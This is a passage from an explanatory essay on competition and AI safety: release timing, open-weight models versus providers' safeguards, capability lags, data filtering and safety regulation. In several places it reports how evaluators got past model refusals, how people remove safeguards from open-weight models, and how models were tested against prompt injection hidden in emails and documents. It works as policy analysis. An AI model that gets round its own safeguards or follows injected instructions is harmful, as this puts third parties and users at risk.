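With a first-mover share of 70%, each company does better by releasing early whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and earn $151 million each, although they would have earned $161 million each if both had waited. At 55%, waiting is better if the rival waits, but releasing early is still slightly better if the rival releases early. Two companies that release together split the market and the expected loss, so each has an expected loss of $10 million instead of $20 million, and the $11.9 million advantage exceeds that loss. Choi and colleagues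 attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out. In this example, the race disappears only when the first mover's share drops below about 54%.

So easier switching reduces the pressure to release early, but it may have to remove nearly all of the head start to be enough. Switching costs are only one source of that head start. Choi and colleagues point out that an early release brings in user data that can improve the next version, and that a company can use a better model to develop the next one faster. These advantages could remain even if switching were free.

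In this model, commoditization can also encourage early release, because it may make the systems more alike. If both systems are likely to be safe or unsafe together, a company that releases a safe system early is more likely to face a competitor later, so it has more to gain from taking customers first. In the example, the share that makes early release worthwhile against a waiting rival falls from 60% with independent risks to 57% with identical ones. Easier switching could easily outweigh this small change.

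Liability matters more than easy switching. If an unsafe release cost a company $900 million instead of $1 billion, releasing now would make an average profit of $10 million in the first period, and both companies would do it no matter how easily customers could switch. Easy switching encourages patience only in companies that already expect to pay heavily for a failure, and that condition is hard to meet when the failure harms third parties.

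Thinner margins have a mixed effect. In an extension, Choi and colleagues let competition reduce profits, which gives each company less to gain from an early release. In the example with a 70% share, releasing early against a waiting rival stops being worthwhile if competition cuts second-period profits by more than about 58%. But lower profits also make it more attractive for both companies to wait. In some of the cases they study, this second effect is larger, so the companies race in more situations where both would earn more by waiting.

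### When nobody wants to go first

Choi and colleagues also find the opposite problem: competition can lead to too little early release when tests are unreliable and real use is the best way to find out whether a system is safe. Each company would then prefer its rival to take the risk.

Suppose the two systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. The chance that they are unsafe is 40%, tests catch only 72% of unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps 55% of the market. The other amounts are the same as before. A company that releases alone can expect to lose $28 million over the two periods. Its rival learns from the release whether its own system is safe, and can expect to make $108 million. Together they could expect to make $80 million, but neither company is willing to release alone and take the expected loss. Both wait for the tests instead, and together can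 expect to make about $47 million.

Easy switching makes it more likely that companies will pioneer less than would maximize their combined profits, since a pioneer that keeps few of its customers gets little in return for the risk. Whether that is bad depends on who a failure would hurt. Choi and colleagues find that society is better off when both companies wait, if a failure would do enough harm to the public and the two periods count about equally.

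Choi and colleagues model the timing of a release. The companies in their model can't spend money to make their systems safer, and the researchers leave such spending to future research. They also assume that withdrawing an unsafe system prevents further harm. This fits hosted systems better than open-weight ones, which developers can't recall. They nevertheless suggest public support for open-weight models as a way to reduce first-mover advantages, because cheaper alternatives make it easier for customers to leave the leading companies.

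### Choosing among imperfect providers

A customer may benefit from a choice of providers even if none of them fully shares the customer's goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Each model favors treatments that work, but also favors its sponsor's drugs. If the biases cancel out, the average of the models' goals matches the doctor's goal.

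Suppose honest advice would improve the doctor's results by 10 points. Since the doctor's goal is the average of the providers' goals, the providers' average payoff would also rise by 10 points. At least one provider must then gain by switching to honest advice, so the current situation can't last. Collina and colleagues allow the biases to cancel imperfectly, requiring only that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes within a distance ε of the user's goal. In any equilibrium, the user then does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model, provided that such a model could have led the user to the best choice.

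Another of their results is closer to the shop's situation. The user tries every provider, works out which one serves them best, then uses only that one, and again does about as well as with a perfectly aligned model. This result doesn't depend on the extra assumption about what a perfect model could convey, but it still requires the condition about averages. It also requires users to judge the providers accurately, which is easier for refund advice than for rare failures.

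Collina and colleagues tested the condition by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. One prompt represented a human, and up to 100 rewordings of it represented different AI systems. The best weighted average of the rewordings' answers matched the "human" answers substantially better than any single rewording's did. They found a similar pattern with movie ratings and real people's answers to opinion polls. These experiments make the condition plausible when providers err in different directions. But if every drug company wants doctors to prescribe more drugs, no average of their goals will remove that bias. AI companies could likewise share an interest in keeping people talking to their chatbots.

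The theorem also concerns only the user's goals, and some users want to hurt other people. If every provider is determined to prevent biological attacks, no average of their goals will match those of a person planning one. But a single provider that aims only to please its customers would satisfy the theorem's condition, and that person could then expect good service from the market too.

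## Whether local models make providers' safeguards pointless

If every AI provider refused to help someone plan an attack, that person could still download an open-weight model and run it beyond the reach of providers' safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but users can switch them off. They also point out that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, but could not recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

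Suppose a careful provider notices that a customer is using its model to break into companies' networks, and closes the account. The customer switches to a local model and carries on. The provider has lost a subscription and can no longer see what the attacker is doing, while the victims are no safer. If its filters also drove away some security staff who were testing their own networks, the provider has lost more revenue without protecting anyone. Commoditization makes this worse, because the more alike the models are, the less a misuser loses by switching.

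But this only follows if most people blocked by a provider then switch to a local model, and it serves them nearly as well.

### How much misuse a safeguard prevents

A simple formula can show how much depends on each of those conditions. It is only an illustration, and its inputs are invented.

Suppose a provider's safeguards stop a share *b* of the misuse that people attempt on its service. A share *d* of what they stop moves to a local model, which serves the misusers *k* times as well as the provider's model would have. The share of misuse that the safeguards prevent is then

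$$b(1-dk)$$

If 100 projects are equally harmful and *b* is 0.9, the provider stops 90 of them. If *d* is 0.5, 45 of those move to a local model, and if *k* is 0.6, they do as much harm there as 27 would have done on the provider's service. The other 10 get past the safeguards, so the total harm equals that of 37 projects, and the safeguards have prevented 63% of the harm. If all 90 blocked projects move (*d* = 1) and do 90% as much harm on the local model (*k* = 0.9), the safeguards prevent only 9%.

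The following table shows the share of misuse prevented when *b* is 0.9.

| Share who move to a local model (*d*) | *k* = 0.3 | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 83% | 77% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 63% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 36% | 9% |

Better filters prevent little additional misuse if nearly everyone they block moves to a good substitute. If 90% move, raising *b*, the share of misuse attempts the filters block, from 0.9 to 0.99 would raise the share prevented from 9% to 9.9%. But if half of the people blocked give up, filters with a *b* of 0.9 prevent 45% of misuse, even when the local model is just as good.

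Counting people can make safeguards look more effective than they are, because the most dangerous misusers are probably also the most able to switch to local models. Suppose 95 casual misusers would each do one unit of harm and five skilled attackers would each do 20. If a fifth of the casual misusers and all of the skilled attackers switch, they make up only 24 of the 100 people but account for 61% of the harm. With *b* at 0.9 and *k* at 0.6, the safeguards then prevent 57% of the harm, rather than the 77% calculated from the number of people who switch.

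A value of 0.9 for *b* may be too high. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, warns that people can consistently get around the safeguards on models with advanced biological and chemical abilities. If *b* were 0.5, the safeguards in the first example would prevent 35% of misuse instead of 63%. But local models would then matter less, because half of the misusers would have no reason to switch to them.

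### How far behind open-weight models are

There is better evidence for *k*, because several groups track how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a general index of ability to when the weights of a model with the same score came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

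The gap between open-weight and closed models grows every day until another open-weight model narrows it, so an average is more informative than the gap on a single date. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the gap averaged four months from January to May. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress with its own index.

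Open models tend to lag further behind on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers train their models to do well on the public tests, or because the answers leak into the training data.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar discrepancy when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42% on an unpublished software test, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's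 overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Hacking has been measured more than any other kind of misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months. It used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to compare closed models with GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on that index. The two groups use different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean that the gap has widened again.

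Raschka adds that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. This matters for judging who leads in research, but it doesn't affect *k*, because people looking to misuse AI couldn't have used those private models.

### What a lag costs a misuser

Depending on the task, a lag of a few months can make almost no difference to a misuser or rule out their plan completely. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show this, as does a study of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both compare an open-weight model with closed models whose filters the evaluators had turned off. This is the right comparison for *k* because it shows what the provider's model could have done for a misuser if nothing had stopped it.

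In the following table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The first three rows come from CAISI and the last three from UK AISI and CAISI. The last column shows the open-weight model's result divided by the closed model's.

| Test | Open-weight model | Leading closed models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | GLM-5.2: 91.4% | 95.5% | 0.96 |
| Hacking puzzles | GLM-5.2: 39.3% | 70.5% | 0.56 |
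| Progress towards working exploits | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | 57.2% | 0.37 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | Kimi K3: 17 | 28.5 | 0.60 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | Kimi K3: 1 in 10 | 7 in 10 | 0.14 |
| Exploits that could run any code on the target | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 |

The local model was an almost perfect substitute for answering science questions, but no substitute for the most serious kind of exploit. The results for the network attack depend heavily on the measure used, since Kimi K3 got 60% as far on average but finished a seventh as often.

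These ratios are only a rough guide to harm. An attacker with unlimited attempts may care less about a low success rate. If each attempt independently has a one in ten chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65%. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and repeated failures on a real network might alert someone. Both kinds of model have improved since these tests in July.

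Much misuse doesn't need a leading model. In the September post *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, security practitioner Sanabria (2026) lists better phishing messages and cloned websites among attackers' current uses of AI, and argues that software flaws from years ago still bring in enough money for opportunistic criminals. If last year's models can write a convincing phishing message, *k* is close to 1 for that purpose, however far ahead the newest closed model is. A lag therefore protects people mainly against things AI has only just become able to do.

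### Running a strong model yourself

The strongest open-weight models need far more than a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, about 44 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte laptop. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page in a Dell hardware catalog pairs the model with a server built around Nvidia's B300 data center chips, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented cloud servers with chips of the same class.

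Misusers can rent servers too, but they need the skill to set them up, and the rental company can ask who they are. It is easier to pay a hosting company that already runs the open-weight model, but then the model isn't local, because requests go through the company's computers. The host could filter requests and close accounts, but some hosts may choose not to, and a misuser can look for one of those.

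Once a model is running, cost is hardly an obstacle. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, so they exclude the work of setting up a server.

Smaller models avoid most of this trouble but are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's research, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year. If that still holds, someone with a good gaming computer in December 2026 can run a model about as capable as the best of December 2025.

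So someone who wants to misuse a model has roughly two choices: one that is a few months behind and awkward to run, or one that is up to a year behind and easy to run. The first choice mostly affects *d*, because fewer people will make the effort. The second lowers *k*.

### What the weights refuse

The refusals trained into open-weight models prevent some kinds of misuse better than others. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 openly malicious hacking requests, such as for help with sabotage or getting past defenses. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly available jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to build an exploit and had no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

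Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking in the joint British and American tests. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models, and that it easily overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals.

GLM-5.2 did better at protecting its own users. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried could hijack it with instructions hidden in emails, calendar events or documents. It also resisted attacks that an automated system kept improving for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the American closed models. These results fit the view that markets reward safety that protects buyers more than safety that protects third parties, although one model isn't enough to establish it.

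All of these tests used the models as their developers published them, but Casper and colleagues report that people have made thousands of versions of open-weight text models with the safeguards disabled. Because users can remove refusals, CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

### Where misusers go

None of these evaluations measures *d*, the share of misuse that moves to a local model after a provider stops it. It would be very hard to measure, because a provider can see that a banned account is no longer active, but not whether its owner downloaded a model, gave up or opened another account under a false name. As Casper and colleagues point out, nobody can centrally monitor open-weight models, so there are no records of the misuse that moves to them.

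Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. The people behind these accounts used a mainstream service even though open-weight models were available, which suggests that some misusers value convenience or a better model more than secrecy, or don't expect to get caught. But the reports describe what these people did before the ban, whereas *d* depends on what they did afterward. The reports also leave out anyone who chose a local model from the start, so we can't use them to estimate how many people misuse local models.

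Sanabria's rule of thumb is that attackers won't do extra work unless they have to. This explains why many would start with a mainstream service, but how they would respond to a ban is harder to predict. Setting up a large model is extra work, so some may go back to methods that don't need AI. A criminal who makes good money with AI may decide the work is worth it.

The most worrying evidence concerns synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making them. Image generators can be small enough to run on a home computer, and mainstream services have strong reasons to block such images, so both *d* and *k* could easily be high. But the finding doesn't show how high *d* is, because many of these offenders may never have tried a mainstream service.

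The *Singapore Consensus* also links powerful open-weight models to many misuse incidents, but it doesn't estimate how many of the people involved had first tried a closed model. *d* is probably higher for image abuse than for sophisticated hacking, since the best models for hacking are larger and the lag matters more. But neither 0.5 nor 1 is an established value for *d*.

A provider could learn a little more by tightening its filters at different times for different groups of customers, then checking whether blocked users came back with new accounts or milder requests. That would help separate users who stay from users who leave, but it wouldn't show where those who left had gone.

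### What a few months are worth

Even if every misuser a provider stops eventually gets equally good help from a local model, the provider's safeguards can still delay the harm by months, and AISI argues that defenders can use that time to prepare. People who protect computer systems can work with the best closed models while attackers have to use worse ones.

How much this delay helps depends on how quickly defenders work. If a new closed model makes it easy to find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders fix 150 a month, a four-month lag before local models catch up would leave attackers with 400 flaws to exploit, and a seven-month lag would leave none. Without the provider's safeguards, attackers could have started looking for flaws on the day the closed model came out.

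The formula omits this benefit because it counts misuse at a single moment. A safeguard that prevents 9% of misuse once a good substitute exists might have prevented most of it in the months before. The case for filtering is therefore strongest for a model's newest abilities and weaker for those that a downloadable model already has.

The delay between closed and open-weight models can be short. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has measured came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI cautioned that its estimate of the delay didn't predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. By July, Kimi K3 had completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had completed the attack in earlier tests.

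Defenders also need time to get their fixes to users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users in an update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A public fix can thus reveal the flaw to attackers, which leaves defenders with less time than the lag alone would suggest.

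The response to a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in October 2026 gives some idea of what preparation looks like. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes the wave as the moment when the hacking risks of AI began to materialize. Lambert's best guess is that more people and resources have since gone into patching, and he sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that "the system" is working. But he also expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

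A delay of a few months probably gives less protection against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because society can't strengthen people's immune systems as quickly as it can patch a browser. But some defenses work whichever model an attacker uses. For example, the *Singapore Consensus* recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone who got instructions from a local model.

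### What developers can do before release

Open-weight developers can still decide, before release, what a model learns. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on a Reuters story, the cuts covered the training data and the simulated environments in which the model learned by trial and error. Moonshot said it didn't want to publish weights that raised the absolute limit of hacking ability.

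*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's own test of how well its models exploit real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts made the model somewhat worse at hacking, but it still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

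The effect on attackers was smaller still, because they could choose a different open-weight model. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks. If Moonshot had released the unfiltered version, the better of the two scores would have been 90.5%, so the cuts lowered it by about five percentage points rather than nine and a half. One developer's restraint can lower *k* only as far as the next best open-weight model allows.

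The model still seems competitive after the cuts. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reported 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cuts protect third parties, and most buyers would hardly notice them, unlike a filter that interrupts their work. Companies that want to test their own defenses with the model would notice, because they lose some of the same ability that attackers do.

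Removing dangerous material from the training data has a major advantage over training a model to refuse, which may leave the knowledge in the model. A model that never saw the material has to acquire that knowledge. The *Singapore Consensus* calls careful selection of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

Research on how well filtering works is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which filtering significantly reduced what models knew about biological risks, but also a study of gpt-oss in which one version of filtering was ineffective. The effects seem to last better when filtering removes material on a whole field of science or engineering than when it targets a niche topic or a general tendency, such as rudeness. It is unclear how well filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

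In one of the studies, by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. But the filter threw out many harmless documents. Developers also may not discover a filtering mistake until the end of a long training run, when correcting it could mean starting again.

Researchers are also trying to develop tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to survive attempts to remove them or to teach the model something harmful. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training on enough data can defeat any such safeguard. The realistic aim is to make tampering expensive and tedious. This could still stop people with little money or skill, which would lower *d*, but it would do less to stop a well-funded group. The safeguard also has to hold in every copy of the model, because one person who defeats it can share the altered version with everyone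 else.

Before publishing a model's weights, developers can test what it could do after someone has deliberately modified it. Casper and colleagues recommend this because a test of the original version can be falsely reassuring. They also suggest releasing models in stages, starting with limited access, so that developers can look for unexpected uses and change their plans while they still control the model.

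Moonshot's releases have left a short interval of this kind. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on October 23 and published the weights on November 4. In July, it had announced a similar delay for Kimi K3, and UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment four days before the weights were due. Eleven or 12 days is enough for some tests but leaves little time to retrain a model that fails them.

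A careful developer can't prevent a less careful one from publishing a more dangerous model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a powerful model was safe to release openly. They noted that one company could consider a model too dangerous to publish while another published a similar one after minimal evaluation. They hadn't yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by July 2025, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety.

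### What open weights offer

Restricting open-weight models would also have drawbacks. AISI worries about their misuse but says they bring "real benefits". They let organizations keep data in-house, adapt a model to a particular task, and rely on it for years without a provider changing or retiring it. They also put pressure on closed providers' prices. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires examining the weights. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, which let independent researchers study a model close to the best available.

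Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how open models benefit people whom commercial providers have little reason to serve. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, and the communities that supplied the recordings keep control of them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. These are good arguments for open models in general but weaker arguments for publishing the most powerful models, because a model that runs on a phone has little to do with the risks of one that needs a server.

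The overall economic benefit of advanced open-weight models is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of them and had to infer the models' value from research on open science and open-source software.

Open weights can also help defenders directly. Moonshot argues that they allow more organizations to check their own software for flaws. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk, thinks this is overstated and that the industry shouldn't openly release dangerous capabilities. He points out that a hospital can't change its tactics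 in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

Delangue's argument is most convincing when one fix protects everybody, as with a flaw in a widely used program, and Papadatos's when thousands of separate organizations each have to act. Defenders could use closed models for much of this work, but providers' filters sometimes misclassify defenders as attackers and block them, and a security team in the middle of an attack may not have time to appeal. Local models can help these wrongly blocked defenders as well as banned attackers.

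## The case for a common safety floor instead of competition on safety

A provider that stops a customer from planning an attack loses some revenue and protects people who will never know about it. Advocates of a common safety floor conclude that such protection shouldn't depend on winning customers. They want law, liability, insurance or certification to hold every seller to the same minimum standard, so that companies compete on everything else. The argument applies mainly to the safety of third parties, since a shop already has a reason to pay for a bot that doesn't leak its customers' addresses.

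### Why a company might want a rule that binds it

Suppose two providers each earn a margin of $10 million a month. Safeguards against weapons misuse cost $1 million a month. If only one provider has them, customers who dislike its refusals move to the other, shifting $3 million of monthly margin. Each provider without safeguards also raises the risk of events that hurt both, such as a disaster that turns the public against AI. That added risk costs each provider an average of $2 million a month. The table shows what one provider earns, in millions of dollars a month.

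| The provider's choice | Rival has safeguards | Rival has none |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 9 | 4 |
| No safeguards | 11 | 6 |

Each provider earns $2 million more without safeguards, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go without them and earn $6 million each, although they would earn $9 million each if both had them. If only one provider has safeguards, it earns $4 million.

A rule changes the choice if breaking it costs more than $2 million a month. If regulators catch a violator only one month in five, the fine has to exceed $10 million. The rule also has to cover both companies. If it covers only one, that company earns $4 million and its rival earns $11 million, which is what the careful company feared.

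Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but no company can pay more than it has. A company worth $10 billion with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm expects to pay at most $10 million, a tenth of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance would make careless companies pay higher premiums before any harm occurs, though insurers may refuse to cover losses that large. Certification only works if somebody can block uncertified products, as browser makers do with websites that lack a valid certificate.

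### The rules in force in late 2026

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and give the companies that build on them the information they need, which mostly protects buyers. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them with simulated attacks, assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. These extra duties mostly protect third parties. By default, a model counts as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

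The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the EU started enforcing the Act a year later, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. Fines for these providers can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, so it covers third-party safety.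 But each company writes its own plan, and the state can't punish it for promising too little, only for breaking its promises. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and in the example above a single fine wouldn't outweigh even one month's gain from dropping safeguards.

The US framework for government access is based on a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

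This is closer to an inspection than a safety floor, because developers don't have to take part or meet a minimum standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the order created the framework for a workable system but should have made it mandatory. The government has other powers, which it used that June to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models.

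It is also unclear which models the framework covers. The White House finalized it in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the framework would leave out open models, though Transformer noted a report the next day that officials were considering including them. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unresolved.

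| Rules | Open-weight developers | Foreign providers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempt from most documentation duties, but not from the duties for systemic risk | Must comply if they offer the model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Same duties as closed developers | No exemption, but hard to enforce against a company with no presence in California |
| US access framework | Reportedly exempt | Voluntary, so nothing compels them to take part |

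Even where a law covers an open-weight developer, a fine doesn't remove copies already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. New federal rules may be difficult too. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. If a safety floor doesn't cover these models, closed providers have to compete with rivals that don't have to meet it, and this disadvantage grows as the models become more alike.

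### How a weak rule can lower safety

A floor can also make a product less safe if it is low and falls on the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a model of two players. One is a provider that makes a general-purpose AI model, and the other is a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, as the online shop does. The game has four steps:

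1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the provider, the specialist or both.
2. The provider decides how safe to make the model, or walks away.
3. The specialist decides how much safety to add, or walks away.
4. The two share the revenue, which is higher the safer the final product is. If either has walked away, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, the payoffs of the provider (*G*) and the specialist (*D*) are

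$$U_G = \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2 \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

Here β₀ is the level of safety the provider reaches, β₁ is the final level, and δ is the provider's share of the revenue. The revenue from each unit of safety is *r*, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the two players' costs. Because the costs are squared, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all $1 million and the provider and the shop share revenue equally. With no rule, the provider brings the model's safety to 0.25 and the shop adds another 0.25, so the bot's safety is 0.5 and each company earns $187,500. The shop would add 0.25 wherever the provider stopped, because its costs start from zero at that point. If the provider did nothing, the bot's safety would therefore be 0.25 and the provider would earn only $125,000.

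Now suppose the regulator requires the shop to reach 0.4, which its bot already exceeds. If the provider does nothing, the shop must reach 0.4 by itself or shut down the bot. The shop can still make $40,000 by complying, so it does. The provider has no costs and earns half of the $400,000 in revenue, or $200,000, which is more than before. The bot's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

The following table shows how this compares with other rules. Profits are in thousands of dollars.

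| Rule | Provider's level | Final safety | Provider's profit | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 188 | 188 |
| Shop must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 200 | 40 |
| Shop must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 297 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 185 | 213 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and shop must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 250 | 250 |

In this example, a rule for the shop alone lowers safety if it sets the minimum between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the provider gains nothing by cutting back. Above it, the final product is safer than before, but the shop's profit disappears.

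Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful range of minimums exists whenever the provider and the specialist both get some of the revenue. The range shrinks as the specialist's share grows. If the specialist kept 80% of the revenue, only minimums between 0.45 and 0.5 would backfire. Safety can still fall if the two negotiate their shares after the regulator announces the rule. With a minimum of 0.49, the division that maximizes their combined profit gives the provider about 88% of the revenue, and safety falls slightly.

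The last row of the table is more hopeful, because both companies earn more under the strict pair of rules. They couldn't have reached the same outcome by agreement. Once the provider had done its part, the shop would earn more by adding only 0.25 than by keeping its promise. The provider would expect this, so it would hold back too. Regulation makes the promises credible, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be one reason companies sometimes ask for it.

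### What the backfiring result depends on

Laufer and colleagues' model assumes that safer products bring in more revenue. That is reasonable for preventing leaked addresses but not for preventing weapons misuse. They also point out that a safety floor cannot backfire when companies invest nothing in safety to begin with. Their warning therefore applies mostly to rules on safety measures that protect buyers, where the case for a floor was already weaker.

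Another assumption that matters is that the shop makes up for the provider's cuts only if a rule forces it to. In Tsoy's model, the travel agencies do so without being forced, and regulation never lowers total safety. Which assumption is better depends on the safeguard. A shop can add its own checks for invented refund policies, but it can hardly remove knowledge of weapons from a model it rents.

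Finally, the example has only one provider. If a rival still offered a model at 0.25, the shop would have a strong reason to switch, because it could earn $187,500 instead of $40,000. The provider that cut back would then earn nothing. Easy switching might therefore prevent a weak rule from backfiring, although Laufer and colleagues leave competition between providers to future research.

The result is a weak argument against the EU's duties for general-purpose models or SB 53. Both apply to the companies that develop the models, and Laufer and colleagues find no backfiring when a rule targets only the provider. The US framework might backfire in another way. According to Transformer, it encourages companies to wait until just before public release to share a model with the government, and their employees can't use the model after that. The AI researcher John Schulman pointed out that companies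 might respond by using earlier, less safe versions internally.

### Whether floors protect the companies that ask for them

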